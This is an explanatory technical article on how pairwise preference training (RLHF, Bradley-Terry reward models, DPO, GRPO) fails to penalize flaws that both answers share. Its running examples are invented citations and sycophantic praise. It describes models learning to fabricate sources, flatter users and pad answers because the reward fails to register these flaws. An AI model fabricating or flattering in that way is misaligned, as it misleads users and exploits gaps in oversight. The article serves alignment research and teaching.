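# Flaws shared by both answers in a pairwise comparison, and how to make them visible

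## How pairwise comparison trains a language model

Language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can learn which answers people want through pairwise comparison. Developers have a model write two answers to the same request, ask a judge which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the one the judge picked.

Suppose a user asks for a study showing that afternoon naps improve memory, and the model writes two answers that cite the same nonexistent paper. Answer A gives the reference and summarizes the supposed finding in two plain sentences. Answer B gives the same reference in a long, muddled paragraph. The annotator (the person judging the answers) prefers A because it is clearer. The training data now contains the request, the two answers and the label "A is better than B", which contains no information about the citation. The label would be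 the same whether the annotator never looked the paper up or searched for it, found nothing, and picked the clearer answer because the form offered only A or B.

A *pair* is two answers to the same prompt, shown together to a judge. A *relative label* records only which answer in the pair is better, while an *absolute rating* is a judgment of one answer on its own, either as a score or as acceptable/unacceptable. A *shared flaw* is one present to the same degree in both answers, like the invented paper.

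The invented paper is also a *hallucination*, which in ordinary use means something false or made up that a model states as fact. Some researchers define the word more narrowly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, uses it to mean making up information on closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where the output should contain only what is in the input. The nap question is not a closed-domain task, so the invented paper would fall outside that definition, and the wider sense is more useful here.

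*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. For example, a user describes a weak business plan, and both answers call it excellent. Here too, some working definitions are narrower. *ReCrit* (2026), a training method for scientific reasoning, counts a solution as sycophantic only if it was correct at first and became wrong after a critique. This definition is easy to score by machine, but it excludes cases like the business plan.

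### From a prompt to a trained model

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, and other researchers later applied it to language models. The steps below describe the InstructGPT version.

1. **Imitation.** OpenAI started from GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict text from the internet. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on a set of about 13,000 prompts. The result is the *base policy* for what follows, meaning the language model as it stands before the training step under discussion.
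2. **Sampling.** The model then answered some 33,000 prompts several times each. A language model draws each next word at random from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers.
3. **Labeling.** Contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, which makes 6 pairs from four answers and 36 from nine.
4. **Reward model.** OpenAI trained a second model to take a prompt and an answer and return a single number, the reward, such that the preferred answer in each pair gets the higher number.
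5. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model answered fresh prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty held the model close to the base policy.

In the last step, the reward model, not a person, scores the answers, so anything the annotators noticed but could not express in a ranking has already been lost.

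OpenAI's labeling form did collect some of this information. Before ranking the outputs, contractors scored each one from 1 to 7 and answered yes or no to a list of possible defects, including hallucination. But the reward model's training loss uses only the rankings. OpenAI also told contractors to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness when labeling training data, then reversed that order for its final evaluations.

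The method still reduced hallucination. On closed-domain tasks, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That difference includes the effect of the imitation step, so it doesn't show how much the rankings contributed. Rankings can help with a *mixed pair*, in which exactly one answer has the flaw, because the annotator can prefer the answer without it.

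### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from "A is better than B" to a number for each answer, the reward model needs a rule connecting the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. In words: the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores. In symbols, with x for the prompt and r for the score,

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

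where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give A a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

The formula is a fairly strong assumption about how people choose. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that it fixes the probabilities for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula requires A to beat C about 78% of the time, but real annotators' choices may not match that figure.

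Training the reward model means making the observed labels as probable as possible under the formula. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)),

which shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. Scores of 2 and 1 produce exactly the same loss as scores of 102 and 101. The labels therefore don't determine where zero lies, and developers have to put it somewhere themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero, and the 2017 experiments likewise normalized rewards to a mean of zero. A high score from such a model means "better than the alternatives", with no built-in line between acceptable and unacceptable. The same subtraction is what makes a shared flaw drop out.

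### Direct preference optimization

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is complicated and often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains the language model directly on the pairs, without either step.

It rests on a piece of algebra. The reinforcement learning step looks for the policy π that earns the highest average reward, minus β times a measure of how far π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, which is normally the base policy. That problem has an exact solution: multiply the reference probability of each answer y by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the solution expresses the reward through the policy:

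r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the rescaling factor, and nobody can compute it cheaply because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair have the same Z(x), and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between their rewards, so the factor cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the two answers:

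−log σ( β log [π(preferred | x) / π_ref(preferred | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] ).

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. In the nap example, DPO makes answer A more likely and answer B less likely, though both contain the fake reference. DPO doesn't use a reward model, but it still trains on the same label, "A is better than B".

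### Why comparisons and not scores

People could instead score each answer separately. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Their contractors watched two video clips of one or two seconds each and usually answered within 3 to 5 seconds. The researchers also tested the two kinds of feedback against each other, using a program in place of the human judge. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

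With comparisons, annotators also don't have to agree on what a 5 means on a scale from 1 to 7. On such a scale, a strict grader and a generous one can give different scores while ranking every answer the same way. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still gives this reason. It describes human ratings as costly, slow and inconsistent, with comparisons addressing the inconsistency and the reward model reducing the cost. Comparisons are not perfectly consistent either. OpenAI's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

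Developers also collect preference data because people can often tell which of two answers is better when they couldn't write the better one, as the RLHF researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF. He adds that developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as with two poems about a goldfish. The nap question fits that description poorly, because one label has to cover both the rater's taste in writing and the factual question of whether the paper exists.

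Annotators sometimes can't rank a pair, and early protocols handled this differently. In the 2017 experiments, annotators could mark two clips as equally good, which was recorded as a 50/50 label, or as impossible to compare, which excluded the pair from the data. OpenAI's form for InstructGPT encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, but the team dropped tied pairs before training the reward model. Anthropic's early preference collection used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one answer in every pair.

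A tie still helps train the reward model, because under the Bradley–Terry formula a 50/50 label pulls the two scores together. Christiano and colleagues thought ties were informative as long as they were not too common. But the label is the same whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible. OpenAI's contractors could give two bad answers low scores on a separate 1-to-7 scale, but the reward model's training loss did not include those scores.

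### Who judges, and where the answers come from

The judge may be a paid contractor, a user or, increasingly, another language model. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side and recorded which one they chose. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a training recipe from the chip company NVIDIA, uses a version of the Qwen3 model to compare every pair of answers that the model being trained produces for a prompt.

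The *sampler* is whatever produces the candidate answers, either a model with its settings and prompt or a person. The two answers in a pair can come from different samplers, but Zhang and Ranganath note that in open preference datasets they often come from the same one. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were between outputs of the supervised model, and the DPO recipe outlined by Rafailov and colleagues draws both answers from the reference policy.

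Developers compare two answers from the same model partly because generating a second one takes little extra effort. They also want comparisons between answers their own model writes because a reward model is reliable only on the sort of answers it has seen. Without up-to-date comparisons, training can go wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up the same rally forever.

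The two answers don't always come from the same model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the makers of the open model Olmo 3 assembled 125,000 of their DPO pairs by having GPT-4.1 choose winning and losing answers from a pool of 23 models. When both answers do come from one model, they draw on the same learned associations, so an invented paper that appears in one has a fair chance of appearing in the other.

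### Comparisons alongside other signals

By 2026, comparisons were one of several training signals. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes human feedback from verifiable rewards and rubrics. Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks mathematics or code. With rubrics, an AI judge marks an answer against explicit criteria, and the marks are combined into a score.

Developers combine these methods in different ways. *Olmo 3* (2025) used DPO first and verifiable rewards afterwards, which gave better overall results than skipping DPO. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) put RLHF last. Six months later, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combined RLHF and verifiable rewards in one stage, sending each answer to a reward model or a checking program depending on the task. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced the conventional reward model with the language model itself, which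 judged hard-to-check answers using rubrics. According to the practitioner's guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference training entirely for reasoning and agent work.

Programs can check whether a sum is right or code passes its tests, but a request for a study about naps comes with no such test. Unless the developer builds a check for citations or writes one into a rubric, the answers will probably go to a judge who compares them or to a reward model trained on comparisons.

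## Why a flaw in both answers leaves no mark on the label

Let f(x, y) measure how much of a given flaw appears in answer y to prompt x. For invented citations, f could be 1 if the answer cites a nonexistent paper and 0 if it doesn't, or it could count the invented papers. A pair shares the flaw when f(x, A) = f(x, B). This definition covers one flaw and one pair at a time. For example, the two nap answers share the invented paper but not the muddled writing.

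### The labels fix gaps, not levels

Suppose the ideal score for an answer is q(x, y), which covers everything else that matters about it, minus a penalty λ for each unit of the flaw:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) − λ f(x, y).

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = q(x, A) − q(x, B) − λ [f(x, A) − f(x, B)].

When both answers contain the same amount of the flaw, the bracket is zero and λ disappears. If A leads B by one point on everything else, A has a 73% chance of winning whether λ is 0, 5 or −5. The label is equally probable whether invented citations carry a heavy penalty, no penalty or a bonus, so collecting more such labels can't show which is right.

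The same thing happens with any amount C(x) that someone adds to the score of every answer to a prompt:

σ([r(x, A) + C(x)] − [r(x, B) + C(x)]) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves this for constants that depend only on the prompt. An invented citation, however, is a property of the answers. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) covers that case too, because it allows the constant to come from whatever the answers to the prompt have in common.

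An arbitrary constant in the reward would do no harm if it applied to every answer the model could give. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy. But the penalty for an invented citation is constant only across the answers that someone compared. The model could also have told the user that it knows of no such study, and that answer has f = 0. Raising λ from 0 to 5 doesn't change the difference between the rewards for A and B, so the labels can't determine λ. The change does lower both rewards by five points relative to the reward for the honest answer. With β = 1 in the reinforcement learning step, the odds of writing A instead of the honest answer then fall by a factor of about 148 (e⁵).

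Testing on new comparisons won't expose the problem if both answers in each test pair share the flaw, because λ cancels in every pair. Zhang and Ranganath prove that any evaluation of a language model based only on preference data must be some form of win rate. A model that always invents its citations can have a high win rate against another model that does the same.

To show how good the answers are in absolute terms, a judgment has to involve something besides two answers to the same prompt, such as an option to reject every answer shown or a comparison with an answer to a different prompt.

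### One training step, with numbers

The simplest reward model describes each answer with a few numerical features and adds them up with weights:

r(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

Statisticians have used this version of Bradley–Terry since the 1970s. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Write d for that difference, preferred answer minus rejected answer, and w·d for the resulting score gap. The loss on the pair is −log σ(w·d). Since the derivative of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), a training step with step size η changes the weights by

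η (1 − σ(w·d)) d.

The factor 1 − σ(w·d), the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong outcome, is the same for all the weights, so each weight moves in proportion to the gap between the two answers on its own feature. If both answers score the same on a feature, its weight doesn't move, whatever the step size and however many times training repeats the pair.

In the nap example, let the features be clarity, from 0 to 1, and invented citation, 0 or 1. Both weights start at zero and the step size is 1. The annotator prefers A, so the feature difference is d = (1 − 0, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). The score gap starts at zero, so the factor is 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. The clarity weight moves to 0.5 and the citation weight stays at 0. Answer C below is honest but a bit plainer, and the annotator never saw it.

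| Answer | Clarity | Invented citation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear, fabricated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: muddled, fabricated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: plainer, honest | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The reward model now ranks the clear fabrication above the honest answer and gives it a 55% chance of winning a comparison. Repeating the pair raises the clarity weight to 0.88 after a second step and 1.17 after a third, and A's lead over C grows with it.

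Training on the pair doesn't remove an existing penalty, either. If the citation weight had started at −2, it would have stayed there, and A would have scored −1.5, well below C. In practice, developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned a great deal, so it may already favor or penalize invented sources before it is trained on any pairs.

### The same cancellation in DPO

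The DPO loss also fails to register a flaw that both answers share, because it depends only on the gap between the two answers' values of β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Multiplying the policy's probability for both answers by the same factor k adds β log k to both values, which leaves the gap unchanged. Suppose the reference policy gives A a 20% chance, B 10% and the honest answer C 10%. (Real answers longer than a few words have far smaller probabilities.) A policy that cuts A to 2% and B to 1% and raises C to 37% has almost stopped fabricating, but its loss on the pair is still log 2, or about 0.69, as it was before training. The loss would be the same if the freed probability had gone to a fourth answer worse than A and B.

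The cancellation also happens at the level of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a model's answers. A DPO step raises the probability of each token in the preferred answer, given the text before it, and lowers the probability of each token in the rejected one. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *TAB-PO* that these effects cancel exactly before the first point where the two answers differ. They studied the extraction of structured records, where a right and a wrong output can be nearly the same text, and they point out that a model unsure about a shared token gets no direct correction. If both nap answers open with the same sentence citing an invented paper, that sentence contributes nothing to the update.

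If the citation comes after the answers have diverged, DPO still pushes it up in one answer and down in the other, but the pushes no longer match exactly because the same words now follow different text. *GAW-PO* (2026) and an earlier method both address this conflict. The net effect can raise or lower the citation's probability. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyzes pairs that differ in a single token somewhere in the middle and finds that, under its assumptions, one DPO step will probably lower the probability of both answers. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) derives a more general result for a small step on one pair, showing that a token in the preferred answer can become less probable even while the gap between the two answers grows.

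So a DPO step may make the invented citation slightly more or less likely. The label doesn't affect which happens, since it would have been the same if the paper had been real.

### Neural networks can move the flaw's weight indirectly

The result that the weight stays at exactly zero needs a separate feature for invented citations. Neural reward models don't have one. They turn each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the *hidden representation* h, and usually compute the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how a training step on A and B changes the score of some other answer y. If only the final weights are training, the change is approximately

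η (1 − σ(score gap)) × h(y)·[h(A) − h(B)].

The score of y rises if its representation lies closer to A's than to B's, and falls in the opposite case.

For example, suppose the representation has just two numbers and greater clarity adds (1, 0) to it, so that h(A) − h(B) = (1, 0). In one network an invented citation adds (0.3, 0.9), and in another it adds (−0.3, 0.9). The same first step as before raises the score for an invented citation by 0.15 points in the first network and lowers it by 0.15 points in the second. Both networks fit the label equally well and differ only in how earlier training happened to arrange their representations.

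In most real systems the representation also changes during training, which adds terms that depend on the network's architecture. Razin and colleagues let everything change in their experiments and still saw the pattern they had predicted. In one experiment, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Ordinary reward models ranked paraphrases of those answers perfectly. The reward implicit in a language model, which is the kind DPO trains, was perfect on the original wording but right on only about 2% of the paraphrases. The update had pushed answers with the same meaning in the opposite direction. If that can happen with the property that decided the labels, I would not count on side effects to make a shared flaw less likely.

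Correlations across the dataset can also change how much weight a reward model gives the flaw. A label doesn't record which quality decided it, so the model has to rely on patterns over many examples. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if preferred answers often have features like "high detail" or "polite tone", the model may give those features more weight everywhere, even where they are irrelevant. A citation makes an answer look detailed whether or not the paper exists, so extra weight on detail would raise the score of answers with fabricated citations, while extra weight on caution would probably lower it.

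These indirect effects aren't all arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether the level of a reward model's scores is informative, using 378 prompts with four answers each that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They pooled all the answers and kept the 30% with the highest scores. These had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted each prompt's typical score, estimated from separately generated answers, which removes the level but preserves every ranking within a prompt. The average rating of the selected answers fell for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the six were trained on pairwise preferences, so they had learned useful information about levels that their loss did not require.

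That falls short of detecting an invented paper. A reward model could give low scores to all the answers to a hard prompt without identifying what is wrong with them. When the researchers replaced each prompt with one fixed instruction, the correlation between average scores and average human ratings fell from 0.40–0.58 to roughly zero (between −0.03 and 0.15). Much of the information about levels therefore seems to depend on the prompt, although an answer without its question is also an unusual input for the model to score.

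### Unequal amounts, and pairs without the flaw

Two answers can have the same kind of flaw in different amounts. Suppose the clear answer cites one invented paper, the muddled one cites three, and the feature counts invented papers. The annotator again picks the clear answer without checking anything. The citation weight changes by 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −1, a penalty the annotator never intended. If the clear answer had cited three invented papers and the muddled one had cited one, the weight would have changed by +1. Whether such a penalty helps an answer with no invented papers depends on what the network represents. If it represents only whether an answer cites any invented papers, not how many, the two answers are equal again and the weight does not change.

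Other pairs in the data may contain the flaw in only one answer. If we add one such pair to the worked example, with an honest answer preferred over an equally clear fabricated one, the clarity difference is 0 and the citation difference is 0 − 1 = −1, so the citation weight moves from 0 to −0.5. Answer A now scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while the honest answer C still scores 0.3. This one pair reverses the ranking, and it could have come from a prompt on an unrelated topic.

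Whether a shared flaw is "never penalized" therefore depends on the scope of the claim:

- For one pair, it is true of the label, which favors no penalty over any other. In a linear model the flaw's weight doesn't move at all.
- For one prompt, it is true of the labels if every pair of answers to that prompt shares the flaw. It need not be true of the trained reward model, which applies weights from other prompts here too. During reinforcement learning it scores answers one at a time, so a penalty from elsewhere lowers A and B alike.
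- For a whole dataset, it is true only if no pair anywhere differs in the flaw. Even then, a neural network may acquire a penalty or a bonus by accident.

The claim that a shared flaw leaves no mark on the label is safe for a single pair but usually too strong for a whole dataset. A dataset may also contain pairs in which only one answer has the flaw. How much the dataset's labels reflect the flaw depends on how many of these pairs there are and whether annotators notice the flaw in them.

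### Missed, liked and noisy flaws

Three other failures can also leave a model with invented citations or flattery, but they have different causes and need different repairs.

An annotator can miss a flaw that only one answer has. Suppose two equally clear answers each cite a paper, one real and one invented, and the annotator looks up neither. Each answer is then equally likely to be preferred. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls such a comparison "hard because hidden" rather than "hard because close", where the answers are about equally good. A Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small gap in quality. Xing models the problem by multiplying the true difference by an attention factor. At a tenth of full attention, a one-point difference gives the better answer only a 52.5% chance of winning. By Xing's bound, any method then needs at least 325 labels to identify the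 better answer with 95% reliability.

If a labeler missed a fabrication in only one answer, ten minutes with a search engine would be enough to correct the label, but the search would not help when both answers contain a fabrication. A missed flaw in one answer can do more direct damage, though. If the answer with the fabrication is also clearer and wins for that reason, the first training step raises the citation weight by 0.5.

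Sometimes the annotator sees the flaw and likes it. One answer praises the user's weak business plan, the other explains what is wrong with it, and the annotator chooses the praise. Here the label does contain information about the flaw, but that information is misleading, so collecting more labels from similar annotators reinforces the mistake. Zhao gives a subtler case, in which annotators prefer long answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications. The reward model learns to favor length, so the language model learns to pad its answers. A good statistical fit doesn't rule out these problems, since Xing shows that Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly represent some systematic tastes, such as a preference for familiar formats.

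Random noise is the mildest of these problems if there are enough labels. Suppose annotators try to choose the honest answer but click the wrong button 20% of the time. The honest answer wins 80% of its comparisons, and its fitted score lead approaches log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. The penalty for fabrication is too small but has the right sign, and more labels make the estimate more precise. The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for some randomness of this kind. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each annotator perceives an answer's value with a personal bias, and that the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution.

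Labels can look free of noise even when both answers share a flaw. For example, a thousand annotators could all prefer the clear nap answer to the muddled one.

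## How often training sees an answer without the flaw

Annotators can penalize a flaw only in mixed pairs, where one answer has the flaw and the other doesn't. The number of mixed pairs depends on how often the model's answers have the flaw and on whether those answers are spread across many prompts or concentrated in a few.

### Counting mixed pairs

Write p(x) for the flaw rate on prompt x and p for the average over all prompts. If a model draws two answers to the same prompt independently, both are flawed with probability p(x)², and exactly one is flawed with probability 2p(x)(1 − p(x)). Averaging over prompts gives

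P(both flawed) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

P(mixed) = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

P(neither flawed) = (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p).

Here ρ is the correlation, across prompts, between a flaw in the first answer and the same flaw in the second. It is 0 if the flaw occurs independently in the two answers and 1 if it always occurs in both answers or neither. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a more general version of the first formula to calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. Their version reduces to the first formula when the two models have equal error rates.

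For two answers from one model, the correlation comes entirely from differences between prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variation in a model's benchmark results into a part between questions, because some are harder, and a part within each question, because the model answers differently each time. Applied to a flaw, the total variance is p(1 − p), and ρ is the share of it that lies between prompts:

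ρ = Var(p(x)) / [p(1 − p)].

The table shows three models with the same average flaw rate of 20%.

| Where the flaw occurs | ρ | Both flawed | Mixed | Neither flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time on every prompt | 0 | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 80% of the time on a quarter of prompts, never on the rest | 0.75 | 16% | 8% | 76% |
| Always on a fifth of prompts, never on the rest | 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

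A test that samples one answer per prompt would measure a flaw rate of about 20% for all three models, but sampling a second answer per prompt would distinguish them.

The last row is the worst case for learning from comparisons, because either both answers have the flaw or neither does. A developer could buy 100,000 labels on this model's answers without getting a single mixed pair. In the first row, the same number of labels would include about 32,000 mixed pairs.

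If one answer is flawed, the probability that the other is clean is (1 − p)(1 − ρ), which is 80% in the first row, 20% in the second and 0% in the third. A user also can't avoid concentrated flaws by asking again. Factual errors are plausibly concentrated, since a model may have learned a particular falsehood and repeat it whenever the subject comes up.

A flaw can also lack contrast because nearly every answer has it. If a model flatters the user in 99% of its answers to every prompt, ρ is 0, but both answers flatter in about 98% of pairs and only about 2% of pairs are mixed. A flaw that occurs in 1% of answers to every prompt also makes about 2% of pairs mixed, but each flawed answer then has a 99% chance of being paired with a clean one.

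### Pairs without contrast in real datasets

Few developers publish how many of their pairs share a flaw, but *Llama 2* (2023) gives figures for the safety comparisons Meta collected for its open model. Annotators wrote a prompt, often an adversarial one, and chose between two answers. Meta also recorded whether each answer was safe. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of the pairs, nearly twice the 18% in which the preferred answer was safe and the other was not. Both were safe in the remaining 47%.

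Those shares imply that 44% of the answers were unsafe. If both answers in a pair had the same flaw rate, ρ was about 0.63. Although Meta had tried to make the answers differ by drawing them from two variants of the model and varying the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, an unsafe answer still had a safe partner only about 20% of the time, compared with 56% if the safety of the two answers had been independent.

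The count somewhat understates how often one answer was safe and the other unsafe, because Meta left out such pairs when the annotator preferred the unsafe answer. Two unsafe answers also may not be equally unsafe, so the labels on the 35% may still contain some information about safety.

For a more recent dataset, described in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) paired each of 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria with six sets of retrieved passages. Only three of the six sets contained the passage that answered the question. Four language models answered from each set, and the researchers compared every pair of answers, making 3,600 comparisons. They discarded ties and kept 1,220 pairs, or 34%.

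Most of the other 2,380 comparisons were between two good answers. For the sets without the right passage, we can roughly estimate how many pairs were good and how many were flawed. The only correct response in those sets was to say that the passages were insufficient, and the reported refusal rates imply that about 229 of the 1,200 answers failed to do so. Each answer appears in three comparisons, and in 347 of the 1,800 comparisons only one answer was flawed. That leaves about 170 pairs in which both answers were flawed and about 1,280 in which both were fine.

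A flawed answer was therefore paired with a clean one in only about half of its comparisons, although 81% of all the answers were clean. The answers came from four different models, each at temperature 0, so the shared flaws can't come from one model repeating itself. They arose partly because some sets of passages were harder than others. The models correctly declined 95% of the time when the passages were random, but only about 74% of the time when they were on a related topic.

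Throwing out ties is reasonable if the aim is a clean set of preferences, but it removes the pairs in which both answers are flawed along with the harmless ties. Someone who downloads only the 1,220 remaining pairs can't tell how many of the removed pairs had two flawed answers.

### Why a correct reward may not be enough

Suppose the reward model has learned from the labels to give every flawed answer a low score. The language model still has to learn from those scores, and that also depends on having some answers with the flaw and some without it.

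Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the exact solution to the reinforcement learning step, which reweights the base policy's answers by exp(r/β). For a flaw that an answer either has or lacks, their Corollary 2 gives the change in the flaw rate on one prompt:

change = p(x)(1 − p(x)) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x).

In this formula, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the base policy's flawed answers, m₀ is the same average over its clean answers, and Z(x) is the average over all its answers. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) If the reward favors clean answers, m₁ is smaller than m₀ and the flaw becomes rarer. But when every answer has the flaw, 1 − p(x) is zero and the flaw's frequency doesn't change, however large the penalty.

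The result is easier to work with as odds, the probability of a flawed answer divided by the probability of a clean one. Training multiplies these odds by m₁/m₀. The table shows the effect of a reward that cuts them tenfold.

| Flaw rate before | Odds before | Odds after | Flaw rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9.9 | 0.91 |
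| 1 | no clean answers | no clean answers | 1 |

The change is proportional to p(x)(1 − p(x)) only when training pressure is weak, because Z(x) also depends on the flaw rate. This is why the flaw rate in the table falls slightly further from 0.90 than from 0.50. When the flaw rate is close to 1, however, there are too few clean answers for the reward to have much effect.

A stronger reward can partly make up for this. If every clean answer scores higher than every flawed one by the same amount, cutting the odds of a flaw tenfold requires a reward gap of 2.3β. Reducing the flaw rate from 0.99 to 0.09 requires a gap of 6.9β. If the flaw rate is exactly 1, no gap is large enough, because the solution only rescales probabilities that the base policy already assigns.

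A language model gives almost every possible answer some tiny probability, so its flaw rate is never quite 1, but in practice that may not help much. Suppose a model admits that it knows of no nap study once in a million attempts and invents one the rest of the time. If the odds of inventing a study fall tenfold, it will still invent one 99.999% of the time.

A bad reward also does less damage when the base policy rarely produces the answers it favors. Shapira and colleagues note that if annotators favor agreement and the reward model learns to favor it too, a base policy that sticks to the facts whatever the user believes will barely shift. Such a policy produces almost no sycophantic answers for training to amplify.

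The tenfold cut in the odds of the flaw has very different effects on the three models, which all start with an average flaw rate of 20%. The rate falls to 2.4% in the model whose flaw was spread evenly across prompts, and to 7.1% in the model that had it 80% of the time on a quarter of prompts. It stays at 20% in the model that always had it on a fifth of prompts.

The ranking is the same as for mixed pairs because p(x)(1 − p(x)), averaged over prompts, equals p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), which is half the share of mixed pairs. When a flaw is concentrated in certain prompts, the labels therefore carry little information about it, and the optimizer does little to reduce it.

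*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) links training speed to the variance of the reward, for rewards of any kind. The variance on a prompt is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independent answers. The paper proves a lower bound on the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. This bound grows as the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it tenfold. The bound holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and such a model can train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one whose scores are more spread out. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory.

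Reward variance covers everything the reward responds to, though. If all the answers about naps cite invented papers but differ in clarity, the reward still varies, and training makes the answers clearer without teaching the model to stop inventing papers.

Corollary 2 also treats each prompt separately, but a language model, like a reward model, carries over what it learns from other prompts. If training on prompts where the model is sometimes honest raises the chance of the honest nap answer from one in a million to one in a hundred, the model will give that answer often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

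### Groups in which every answer fails

Many developers now train with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), especially on mathematics and code. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and a checking program or reward model scores each one. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for every answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the tokens in answers with positive advantages more likely and those in answers with negative advantages less likely. Suppose a program gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and one answer in a group of eight is correct. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt has no effect on the model apart from any penalty for drifting away from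 the base policy. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

If the reward model also scores style, the group still affects training, but the penalty for their shared flaw cancels out. Suppose four answers about naps score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for clarity, and each loses 5 points for an invented paper. Subtracting the group mean leaves −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the same values as without the penalty. The same cancellation occurs in the Bradley–Terry formula, with a pair instead of a group.

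When the flaw rate is 50%, all eight answers in a group are flawed in only 0.4% of groups. That share rises to 43% at a flaw rate of 90% and 92% at 99%. Larger groups help slowly. At a flaw rate of 99%, 85% of groups of 16 answers and 53% of groups of 64 still have no unflawed answer, and a developer would need about 300 answers for a 95% chance of getting at least one.

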